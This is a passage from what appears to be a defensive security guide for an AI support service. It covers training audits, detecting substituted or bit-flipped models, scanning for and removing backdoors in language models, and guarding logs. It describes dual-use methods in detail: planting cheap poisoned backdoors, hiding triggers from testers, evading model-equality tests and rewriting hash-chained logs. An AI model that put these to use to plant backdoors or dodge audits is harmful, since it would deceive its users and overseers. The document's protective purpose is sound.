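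| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 50 reruns | With 100 reruns | With 260 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| 50 | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |

An intruder who scattered 50 unlisted records over nearly 50 segments of the run would be fairly easy to catch. If the intruder put all 50 into one segment, the same 50 reruns would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding them. Records concentrated in one segment might not work as well as scattered ones, particularly if they came early and later training weakened their effect.

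All these figures assume that rerunning an altered segment always exposes the change. This fails in several situations:

- The auditor allows for hardware differences, and the attacker keeps the change within that allowance.
- The poison was already in the approved data, so the rerun reproduces it.
- The auditor uses the same compromised software or badly chosen seed as the trainer.
- The trainer learns which segments the auditor will check before fixing the record, and leaves those alone.

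The trainer should publish the Merkle root of all the snapshots before the auditor chooses which segments to check, so that the trainer commits to the snapshots without knowing the choice. The auditor must also confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with. Otherwise an attacker could alter the weights between two segments, and both would pass. The hash of the final segment's ending weights must also match the hash of the model the company serves.

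Spot checks save computation but require more storage. The trainer can't know which segments the auditor will choose, so it has to keep the weights from the start of all 1,000 segments. For the support company, that comes to 140 terabytes. If the company trains only a small add-on, it can save just the add-on at the start of each segment and keep one copy of the base model.

### Detecting a substituted model

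Training a model correctly doesn't protect users if the live service runs a different one. An outside firm that hosts the model might substitute a smaller one to save money, or an intruder might load a poisoned copy. Signed weights and hardware attestation of the running software both help, but a customer who can only send questions and read answers needs a test based on the answers.

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a single unexpected answer proves little, and a statistical test compares many. Suppose the genuine model starts its reply to a certain question with "Sorry" 70 per cent of the time, and a substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. In 100 replies, the genuine model would nearly always start between 61 and 79 with "Sorry", while the substitute would usually start about 50 that way. Ten replies would be too few to tell the two apart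 reliably. Real tests compare whole replies to many questions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With about ten replies to each of a set of questions, it detected a typical change to a model 77 per cent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes its answers, so these differences don't mean that anyone had attacked the services.

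These tests work best when a substitute behaves differently on ordinary questions. A copy with the refund backdoor might behave almost exactly like the genuine model until someone typed the code. A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Recomputing live answers

The company can check answers given to real customers by having an auditor recompute some of them. For each chosen conversation, the auditor needs the full input, the model version, the settings and the random seed. The auditor runs the input through a trusted copy of that model version with the same settings and seed, then compares the answers. If the auditor chooses the conversations afterwards, the host can't single them out when answering.

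Rounding causes trouble here too. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. The numbers can change just because a question is processed alongside different customers' questions. Some researchers treat small discrepancies as harmless, but Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown this tolerance to be safe against a provider who deliberately hides changes within it. Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance, once it works for whole models.

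Recomputing a handful of conversations would probably reveal a wrong model if it had produced every answer, but rare substitutions are much harder to catch. Suppose an intruder sends 100 of a day's 1,000,000 conversations to a poisoned model. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would require recomputing nearly 30,000. The company would also have to keep enough customers' text to draw the sample from.

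### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the serving machine has loaded and checked them. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1, and some bits affect the weight's value far more than others. In the 16-bit format from the rounding example, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent, the part that sets the scale, changes it to 32,768.

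Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. The attacker's program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory, and the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). One well-placed flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when a cloud provider shares one GPU among customers.

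Users would notice this sabotage because it made the model nearly useless. A flip that planted a working backdoor and left everything else intact would be more dangerous, but the Toronto experiments did not demonstrate one.

The main defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. It may not repair several flips close together. On the A6000, the operator can turn it on, which reduces speed by up to 10 per cent and memory capacity by about 6 per cent. The support company can add protection by renting whole GPUs instead of sharing them. It can also hash the weights in GPU memory from time to time, because checking the signature of the file on disk would not reveal an attack on the loaded copy. If a check fails, the company should reload the weights from the signed file and recompute some of the answers given since the last successful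 check.

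## Testing a finished model for backdoors

Suppose the support company downloads a base model with a valid signature, but the publisher hasn't disclosed the training data. The signature can't rule out poison in that data, and the company can't repeat the training without that data, so it can only examine the model itself.

### A poisoned model for under $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed that one person can cheaply poison an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security firm Semgrep. Digital Trends reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then trained the model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The process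 took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear wrote on social media that she had made a real backdoor, according to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. Neither report names the model, gives a success rate or describes a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everybody, a tester could find the problem by reading some of the code it wrote, but the problem would be much harder to find if the flaws appeared only after a secret trigger.

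Ten examples is fewer than the 20 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in one set of runs. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which researchers planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, though it says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. In reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that reverse engineering is beside the point, and that buyers need a verified history of the model, reproducible training, and evidence of any tampering. Those would help, but nobody can yet verify the complete training of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the company still has to test what it downloaded.

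### Trying chosen prompts

The simplest test is to send the model prompts and read its answers. It works even if the company can reach the model only over the internet, but it depends on the prompts including the trigger or something close to it.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to take harmful actions, such as transferring money, when its input contained a trigger. The backdoors worked about 100 per cent of the time with the trigger and 0 per cent without it, so a test without the trigger would not reveal them. Some triggers were ordinary features of a conversation, such as a request in French or in very formal English. Others were details in the system prompt, such as a user's location in Reykjavik or connection from a particular block of internet addresses.

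A tester who varied the language and tone would probably find the first kind. The block of addresses is much harder to hit, because it contains only one in 65,536 possible addresses.

If 3,000 varied prompts produce no bad answers, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. A model with a backdoor that responds to one secret code can easily meet that standard, so the test has no general detection rate. The audits of Phantom Transfer showed that auditors have also struggled with poison that has no obvious trigger.

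Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier for testers to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which might also respond to just the first part of that trigger. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words from the original trigger could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

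If the first five characters of the refund code "kx7q2m9d" were enough to trigger the backdoor, a tester would have only about 60 million combinations to try. At a million a day, that would take two months instead of more than 7,000 years. But an attacker can prevent this shortcut by training the model to ignore near misses.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, tries to make the model reveal the trigger. It works in three steps:

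1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate messages in a conversation. Backdoored models often respond by repeating fragments of their poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that stand out in those fragments.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. The scanner then ranks the candidates.

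The scanner requires access to the model's weights, but no training or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 per cent) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

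Semgrep's claim that no reliable detection method exists is therefore too strong for simple backdoors, though it still holds for backdoors in general. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the support company's model. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Suppose one in 100 of the models that the company considers has a backdoor of the kind the scanner detects best. If the published rates held, a clean scan would lower the chance that a model has one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. A flag is harder to interpret, because a scanner with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would still pass all 13 clean models in a test about half the time. At that rate, about 85 per cent of flags would be false. To check a flag, staff can try each candidate trigger that the scanner supplies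 and see whether the model misbehaves.

The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored. The backdoor's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways, rather than a fixed phrase. The scanner would work better on the refund code, since all fifty of the contractor's records contain the same string.

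### Examining activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. If a trigger produces an unusual pattern of activations, software might detect the pattern even when the answer looks normal.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model switch languages. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other text with near-perfect F1 scores. F1 falls when a detector misses triggered prompts or flags harmless ones.

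The researchers found those features, however, by comparing prompts they knew contained the trigger with prompts that did not. The support company couldn't do that with an unknown backdoor. The F1 score therefore measures how well the features recognise a known trigger, not how often the method would find a backdoored model.

The method is more useful after staff find a trigger, because they can then use the features to look for that trigger in later prompts. A classifier trained on activations might also detect when a model is about to misbehave, even if nobody knows the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues describe 2024 work that did this using only generic contrasting pairs of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker who knows about such a classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

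### Comparing two models

If the company has a model it trusts, it can look for prompts on which the suspect model behaves differently. Comparing answers is easy, but the two models may give the same answer to every prompt that doesn't contain the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the models' activations instead.

One test for backdoors starts by fine-tuning a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The test then runs new prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations differ. Prompts related to the trigger should rank near the top.

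This test requires the suspect model's weights, a clean model and enough computing power for a short training run. The clean model can come from a different model family. The test prompts must include something related to the trigger, though not necessarily the trigger itself.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For each backdoored model, they scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A copy of the well-known backdoor with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. That was the lowest score among the eight backdoors, perhaps because the trigger, like the refund code, is an arbitrary string that few ordinary prompts resemble.

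Some prompts will always rank highest, even when the suspect model is clean, so these scores are not detection rates, and staff still have to judge whether the top prompts reveal anything. The test also slightly favoured the method, because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

They also tried to defeat their own method by training backdoored models to have activations close to the clean model's. They could not hide the backdoor this way without weakening it, but other attacks might succeed.

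The support company could use this method to compare its fine-tuned model with the base model. It would need to choose the ordinary prompts from conversations that the contractor couldn't edit. Otherwise the comparison model might learn the backdoor too, and the difference would disappear. The comparison also wouldn't expose a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would have it.

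| Test | Access needed | What it assumes | Results on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen prompts | Ability to send prompts | The prompts include the trigger or a near miss | No general rate. Huang and colleagues' backdoors never acted without the trigger. |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | The model memorised its poison, and the trigger is fixed | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged 0 of 13 clean ones |
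| Activation features | Weights, and examples containing the trigger | Staff already know the trigger | Near-perfect F1 on prompts, but no rate for finding unknown backdoors |
| Comparison of activations | Weights, a clean model and a short training run | The test prompts include something related to the trigger | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.17 to 0.31 at random, but no false positive rate |

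### BadBone and the need to test again

A model can also pass these tests because its backdoor isn't active yet. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim adapts the model to a new task, but demonstrates it only on image classifiers.

The victim in this attack uses visual prompt learning, which adapts a model to a new task without changing its weights by learning a border of pixels to put around every image. Beforehand, the attacker learns a similar border, then trains the model to misclassify any image that has both the border and the trigger, a small white square. Repeating these two stages once strengthens the attack. Preparing one small model took about 11.5 hours on a GPU.

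In a test with ten kinds of object, an adapted ResNet50 model assigned 98.7 per cent of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. Without the learned border, the trigger had no measurable effect. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data, because training on a different set of similar pictures worked almost as well.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences. They ran the first four on six backdoored models, covering three designs and two versions of the attack. The trigger leads to one chosen class in the targeted version and to any wrong class in the untargeted version. They ran the last two on one ResNet18 model.

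| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each class | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates parts of the network, then reconstructs a trigger | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Asks 50 classifiers, trained on clean and backdoored models, to judge the suspect | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of the two BiT models, but only 2% to 40% flagged each of the four ResNet models |
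| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy on clean images, then uses it to retrain the model | The targeted attack on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Removes suspicious parts of the network | Suppressed the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to separate poisoned samples from clean ones and make the model forget them | Failed to remove the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 13.9%, close to random guessing |

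Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to the backdoor being dormant during the checks. Dormancy can't explain why the first three defences failed, because Yang and colleagues ran them on models that already had the learned border. The company must therefore test again after adapting a model, but the second test can also miss a backdoor.

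BadBone works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the attacker's recommended way of matching old classes to new ones. Help Net Security says that researchers have no record of the attack in a deployed system.

Language models may also need retesting after fine-tuning. Anthropic points out that researchers can reliably measure some backdoors, such as those that produce vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for the relevant task. Researchers have also planted dormant backdoors that make a language model memorise private data when a customer fine-tunes it, which would be a serious problem for a company training on 200,000 customer records.

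A model should be tested on arrival and again after every change. The support company should therefore test after each monthly fine-tuning run, and again if staff compress the weights or attach an add-on. The later tests should use the exact system prompt, chat template and tools that customers will encounter, since any of these could supply a missing condition that activates a backdoor.

### When further training leaves the backdoor in place

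Staff who suspect a backdoor may hope to remove it by training the model further on clean examples. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested this on models they had trained to give abusive answers when a trigger appeared. They poisoned 20 per cent of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand.

They compared this with two other methods. One replaces a random half of the model's weights with weights from a clean model before fine-tuning. The other, their own, starts with defensive poisoning, in which the defender adds harmless backdoors to the training data, such as the letters "mn" followed by a string of random words. This is meant to make the model process the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in the same way. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers,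 which should disable the unknown one too.

The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still produced abusive answers from Llama2-7B, an older Meta model.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Mixing in clean weights | Defensive poisoning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
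| A fixed sentence about a film | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| The style of text rewritten by GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on only 128 clean examples almost eliminated one backdoor and barely affected the other three. More clean data might work better, but earlier research that Haselhorst and colleagues cite found that backdoors could survive much more extensive safety training. Adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and corrects it, can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

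Kim and Lee's method also worked on the newer Qwen3-8B, reducing abusive answers to 0.5 per cent or less for all four triggers. However, the share of ordinary instructions that Qwen followed correctly fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points compared with the undefended model.

The defender has to add the harmless backdoors to the same dataset that contains the poison. The support company can do this in its own fine-tuning, where it controls all 200,000 records, but not with a base model that someone else has already trained. The poisoned share in the experiment was far larger than the contractor's 0.025 per cent, so the company can't assume the same result.

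### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Huang and colleagues studied a version of defensive poisoning that works on a finished model. The defender fine-tunes the model to learn a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments, adding the defensive backdoor erased the original backdoor about 56 per cent of the time. In many of the other cases, the original trigger kept some or all of its effect, and in others it set off the defender's action instead. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action.

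The second stage was more effective. When the defender trained the model to ignore the known trigger and carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse had the same result in 14 of 18 runs. The researchers found traces inside a treated model suggesting that it still recognised the original trigger, though it no longer acted on it.

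An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 36 per cent of the originals. Training the model to ignore the defensive trigger then left 19 of the 21 original backdoors with a success rate below 5 per cent. These experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated tasks. The attacks weren't designed to survive later training, although Huang and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are designed to do so.

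Staff might instead try to remove the part of the network responsible for the backdoor, but it is easy to choose the wrong part. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off features that reliably recognised the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing languages. Features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, gave better results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway.

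Researchers can check whether a backdoor has been removed because they planted it and know its trigger. The support company wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't tell whether the backdoor was gone or still there. If the backdoor came from the company's own fine-tuning, it would do better to delete the bad records and train again from the signed base model.

### Deciding what to do with a model

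The decision to deploy a model should depend on what it can do as well as on its test results. Even if no one finds the trigger, a hidden refund code is much less useful to an attacker when ordinary software checks every refund against the order database and rejects any that the customer isn't owed.

The decisions below are suggestions for the support company. "Clean tests" means that staff found no confirmed backdoor either on arrival or after adaptation.

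| What staff know | Decision | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher is known, the signature is valid, the tests are clean, and the model only drafts replies for staff to check | Accept | Test again after every change |
| The publisher and tests are equally good, but the model can issue refunds or read private records | Restrict | Limit its permissions, and have separate software or a person approve its actions |
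| A scanner flags a possible trigger, but staff can't make the model misbehave with it | Restrict | Keep the model away from customers while a second team investigates |
| Staff confirm a backdoor in the fine-tuned model but can't reproduce it in the base model, and they trace it to the company's own records | Retrain | Delete the bad records, start again from the signed base model, and repeat all the tests |
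| Staff confirm a backdoor in the base model | Reject | Warn the publisher and choose another model, since there may be more than one backdoor |
| The publisher is unknown, and the model would handle money or private records | Reject | Choose a model with a traceable history, even if this one passes every test |
| Somebody has tried to remove a confirmed backdoor, but no clean earlier version exists | Reject for customer use | Keep an isolated copy for research |

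## Deciding what to log and guarding the logs

Testing can miss a backdoor, so the first sign of one may be in the support company's logs. If a customer types "kx7q2m9d" and gets a refund, the evidence is a single line among that day's million conversations. An intruder who can edit the logs can remove that line. The logs also contain customers' addresses and debts. The company therefore has to decide what to record and control who can read or change it.

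### The least that each purpose needs

Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, which need quite different records. They don't recommend any retention periods, and people at their workshops complained that it is often unclear what to monitor. The entries below are therefore suggestions for the support company.

| What the company checks | The least it must record | Who may read it | How long |
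|---|---|---|---|
| The model works as intended | Model version, and the text of 1,000 random conversations a day with names removed | Quality team | 30 days |
| The service stays up | Time, response time, error code and machine, with no text or account number | Engineers | 90 days |
| People can use and understand it | Ratings, and whether the customer asked for a human | Product team | 90 days |
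| It withstands attack and misuse | Refunds and other actions, the versions of the model, system prompt and detection rules in use, and the encrypted text of every conversation | Security staff, who need a second person's approval to open any text | One year for actions, 30 days for text, and until the case closes for flagged text |
| It complies with the law | Releases, erasure requests, and any decisions that the law requires the company to document | Compliance officer and outside auditors | As long as the relevant law requires |
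| Its wider effects are good | Monthly totals | Anyone in the company | Indefinitely |

Only the security check needs everybody's text, because a record of the refund wouldn't include the code that triggered it. If the company keeps text for 30 days, it stores about 30 million conversations at any time, compared with 365 million if it kept them for a year. But staff who discover a fraud 45 days after it began will have lost the text from the first 15 days, though the refund records would still show which accounts received money.

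One refund can leave records in several places, such as the model server, the refund software and the program that passes messages between them. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The company can give each conversation a random number that appears in every log, so that an investigator can match the entries. Anyone else who can read all the logs can match them too, which is a good reason to give each team only its own row of the table.

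The company should log staff actions too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording who approved each new model, what testing it went through and how it is meant to behave. These entries contain no customer data, so the company can keep them for years. It should also record each time an employee opens a conversation, because otherwise nobody would notice if one were reading a neighbour's complaints.

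### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for some logs. Its data protection law, the GDPR, limits any log that contains personal data.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: build the system to record events automatically throughout its life | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
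| AI Act: keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them | The same dates |
| AI Act: make the system resist attacks, including poisoned data and poisoned models | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| AI Act: protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
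| GDPR: collect only the personal data that a purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary | Nearly every organisation that handles the data of people in the EU | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR: erase a person's data on request, with some exceptions | The same organisations | 25 May 2018 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

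The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and judging creditworthiness. A kettle helpline isn't on it, so the Act probably doesn't require the support company to keep logs. That would change if the company let its model decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The GDPR already applies if the company has customers in the EU.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires a record of events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't require complete conversations. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs also doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A company with a high-risk system could probably satisfy both laws by keeping each decision's time, outcome and model version for six months and deleting the conversation after 30 days.

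Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to an erasure request. It can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to deal with a legal claim. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on an EU website, advises operators to tell people if they log or reuse what people type, and to restrict access to stored inputs that contain personal data.

### DeepSeek's open database

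In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz's researchers found it within minutes by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and looking for unusual open ports, two of which led to the database. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own services.

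The database also gave visitors full control over its operations, so an intruder could probably have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. Wiz only looked at the contents, and DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune's (2025) report on the discovery relied on Wiz's account. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else got in first.

Encrypting the log entries and storing the encryption keys on another machine would have protected the chats even with the database open. The secret keys shouldn't have been in the logs, and software can remove them before it writes an entry.

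### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used the company Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website where developers manage access to its models. An attacker broke into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about those users. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

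Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI a copy of the dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. heise online's *OpenAI reports data theft at web analytics service provider Mixpanel* gives a slightly earlier start, citing Mixpanel's statement that it detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages to its staff on 8 November. OpenAI first described the victims as users of its developer service. In December it added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the developer site.

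A list of OpenAI customers' names, email addresses and account numbers can help someone send them convincing fake messages, as OpenAI warned. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in response. The support company could reduce the same risk by sending an outside analytics firm a random number for each visitor and keeping the names to itself.

### ChatGPT logs in court

Logs can also leave an operator's control lawfully. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*).

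OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The court order in the Times lawsuit suspended this for ordinary ChatGPT accounts and for many businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

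OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

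The court then made OpenAI hand over logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. A magistrate judge rejected this proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting how the parties could use evidence.

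OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied after de-identifying the logs. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again with steps to protect users' identities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

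The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI handled the logs honestly. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI already had searchable, de-identified collections of logs and forced the publishers to settle for the smaller sample by misdescribing those collections. They also accuse it of destroying evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen* (2026). On 14 August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the motion and denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

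People who deleted their chats in the summer of 2025 could not rely on OpenAI to erase them within its usual 30 days. Removing identifying details gives these people only partial protection. The support company shouldn't promise customers that it will always delete their conversations after 30 days, because a court can suspend deletion. Only text that the company never recorded is certain to be out of a court's reach.

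### An attack on a model gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that can connect a company's software to hundreds of language models. Questions and answers pass through it, so it is a convenient place to log them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran when preparing releases.

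The malicious code was in the gateway's own program file. It searched the machine for cloud access keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, says the second version also contained a file that ran automatically. It adds that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the attack with spam.

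Accounts differ on when PyPI blocked the compromised packages. LiteLLM says it did so after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives the time as 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems, and an operator deciding whether to replace its passwords should use that longer period.

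LiteLLM doesn't report that the attackers read or altered anyone's logs. But stolen database passwords might give attackers access to stored logs, and malicious code inside a gateway could in principle change a message before the gateway logged it. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of software, were not affected because the image specified exact package versions. LiteLLM has since started signing these images.

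### A chained log of three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry affects every hash that follows.

The example below records three refunds and uses the same kind of toy fingerprint as the earlier hash tree. Each fingerprint is the last two digits of 3 times the previous fingerprint plus 7 times the refund in dollars. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. For the second entry, 3 × 80 + 7 × 490 = 3,670, so the fingerprint is 70.

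| Entry | Refund | Original fingerprint | After someone changes entry 2 to $49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | $490 | 70 | **83** |
| 3 | $25 | 85 | **24** |

If the intruder changes only the amount, entry 2 still has the fingerprint 70, but anyone who recomputes it gets 83. If the intruder also replaces the fingerprint, the check fails at entry 3.

An intruder with full control of the log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards. The altered log then ends in 24 and is consistent, so only someone who had saved the original 85 could tell that it was false. The same is true if the intruder deletes the last entry, because the first two still form a valid chain. The company must therefore send the latest hash and the number of entries to somewhere that the log's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor or a transparency log.

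The more often the company sends out the hash, the less of the log an intruder can rewrite without contradicting a saved hash. At a million conversations a day, sending it every ten minutes limits the intruder to entries from the last roughly 7,000 conversations. A day's 144 hashes take up less than five kilobytes.

A chain can't reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or a refund that nobody logged. If malicious code in the gateway pays out $490 and logs $49, the chain preserves the wrong amount. To find either problem, the company needs a second record from a system that the gateway doesn't control. Staff could compare the log's daily total with the bank's, and let the refund software keep its own chain. An attacker would then have to falsify all the records in the same way.

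### Erasing a customer from a permanent log

Permanent logs clash with the right to erasure. If the company deletes a customer's entry from the chain, it can no longer check the chain across the gap, and honest deletion looks like tampering. One solution is to make the entry unreadable and leave it where it is:

1. The company gives each customer a random number and a separate encryption key. It stores the key, and the link between the number and the account, outside the log.
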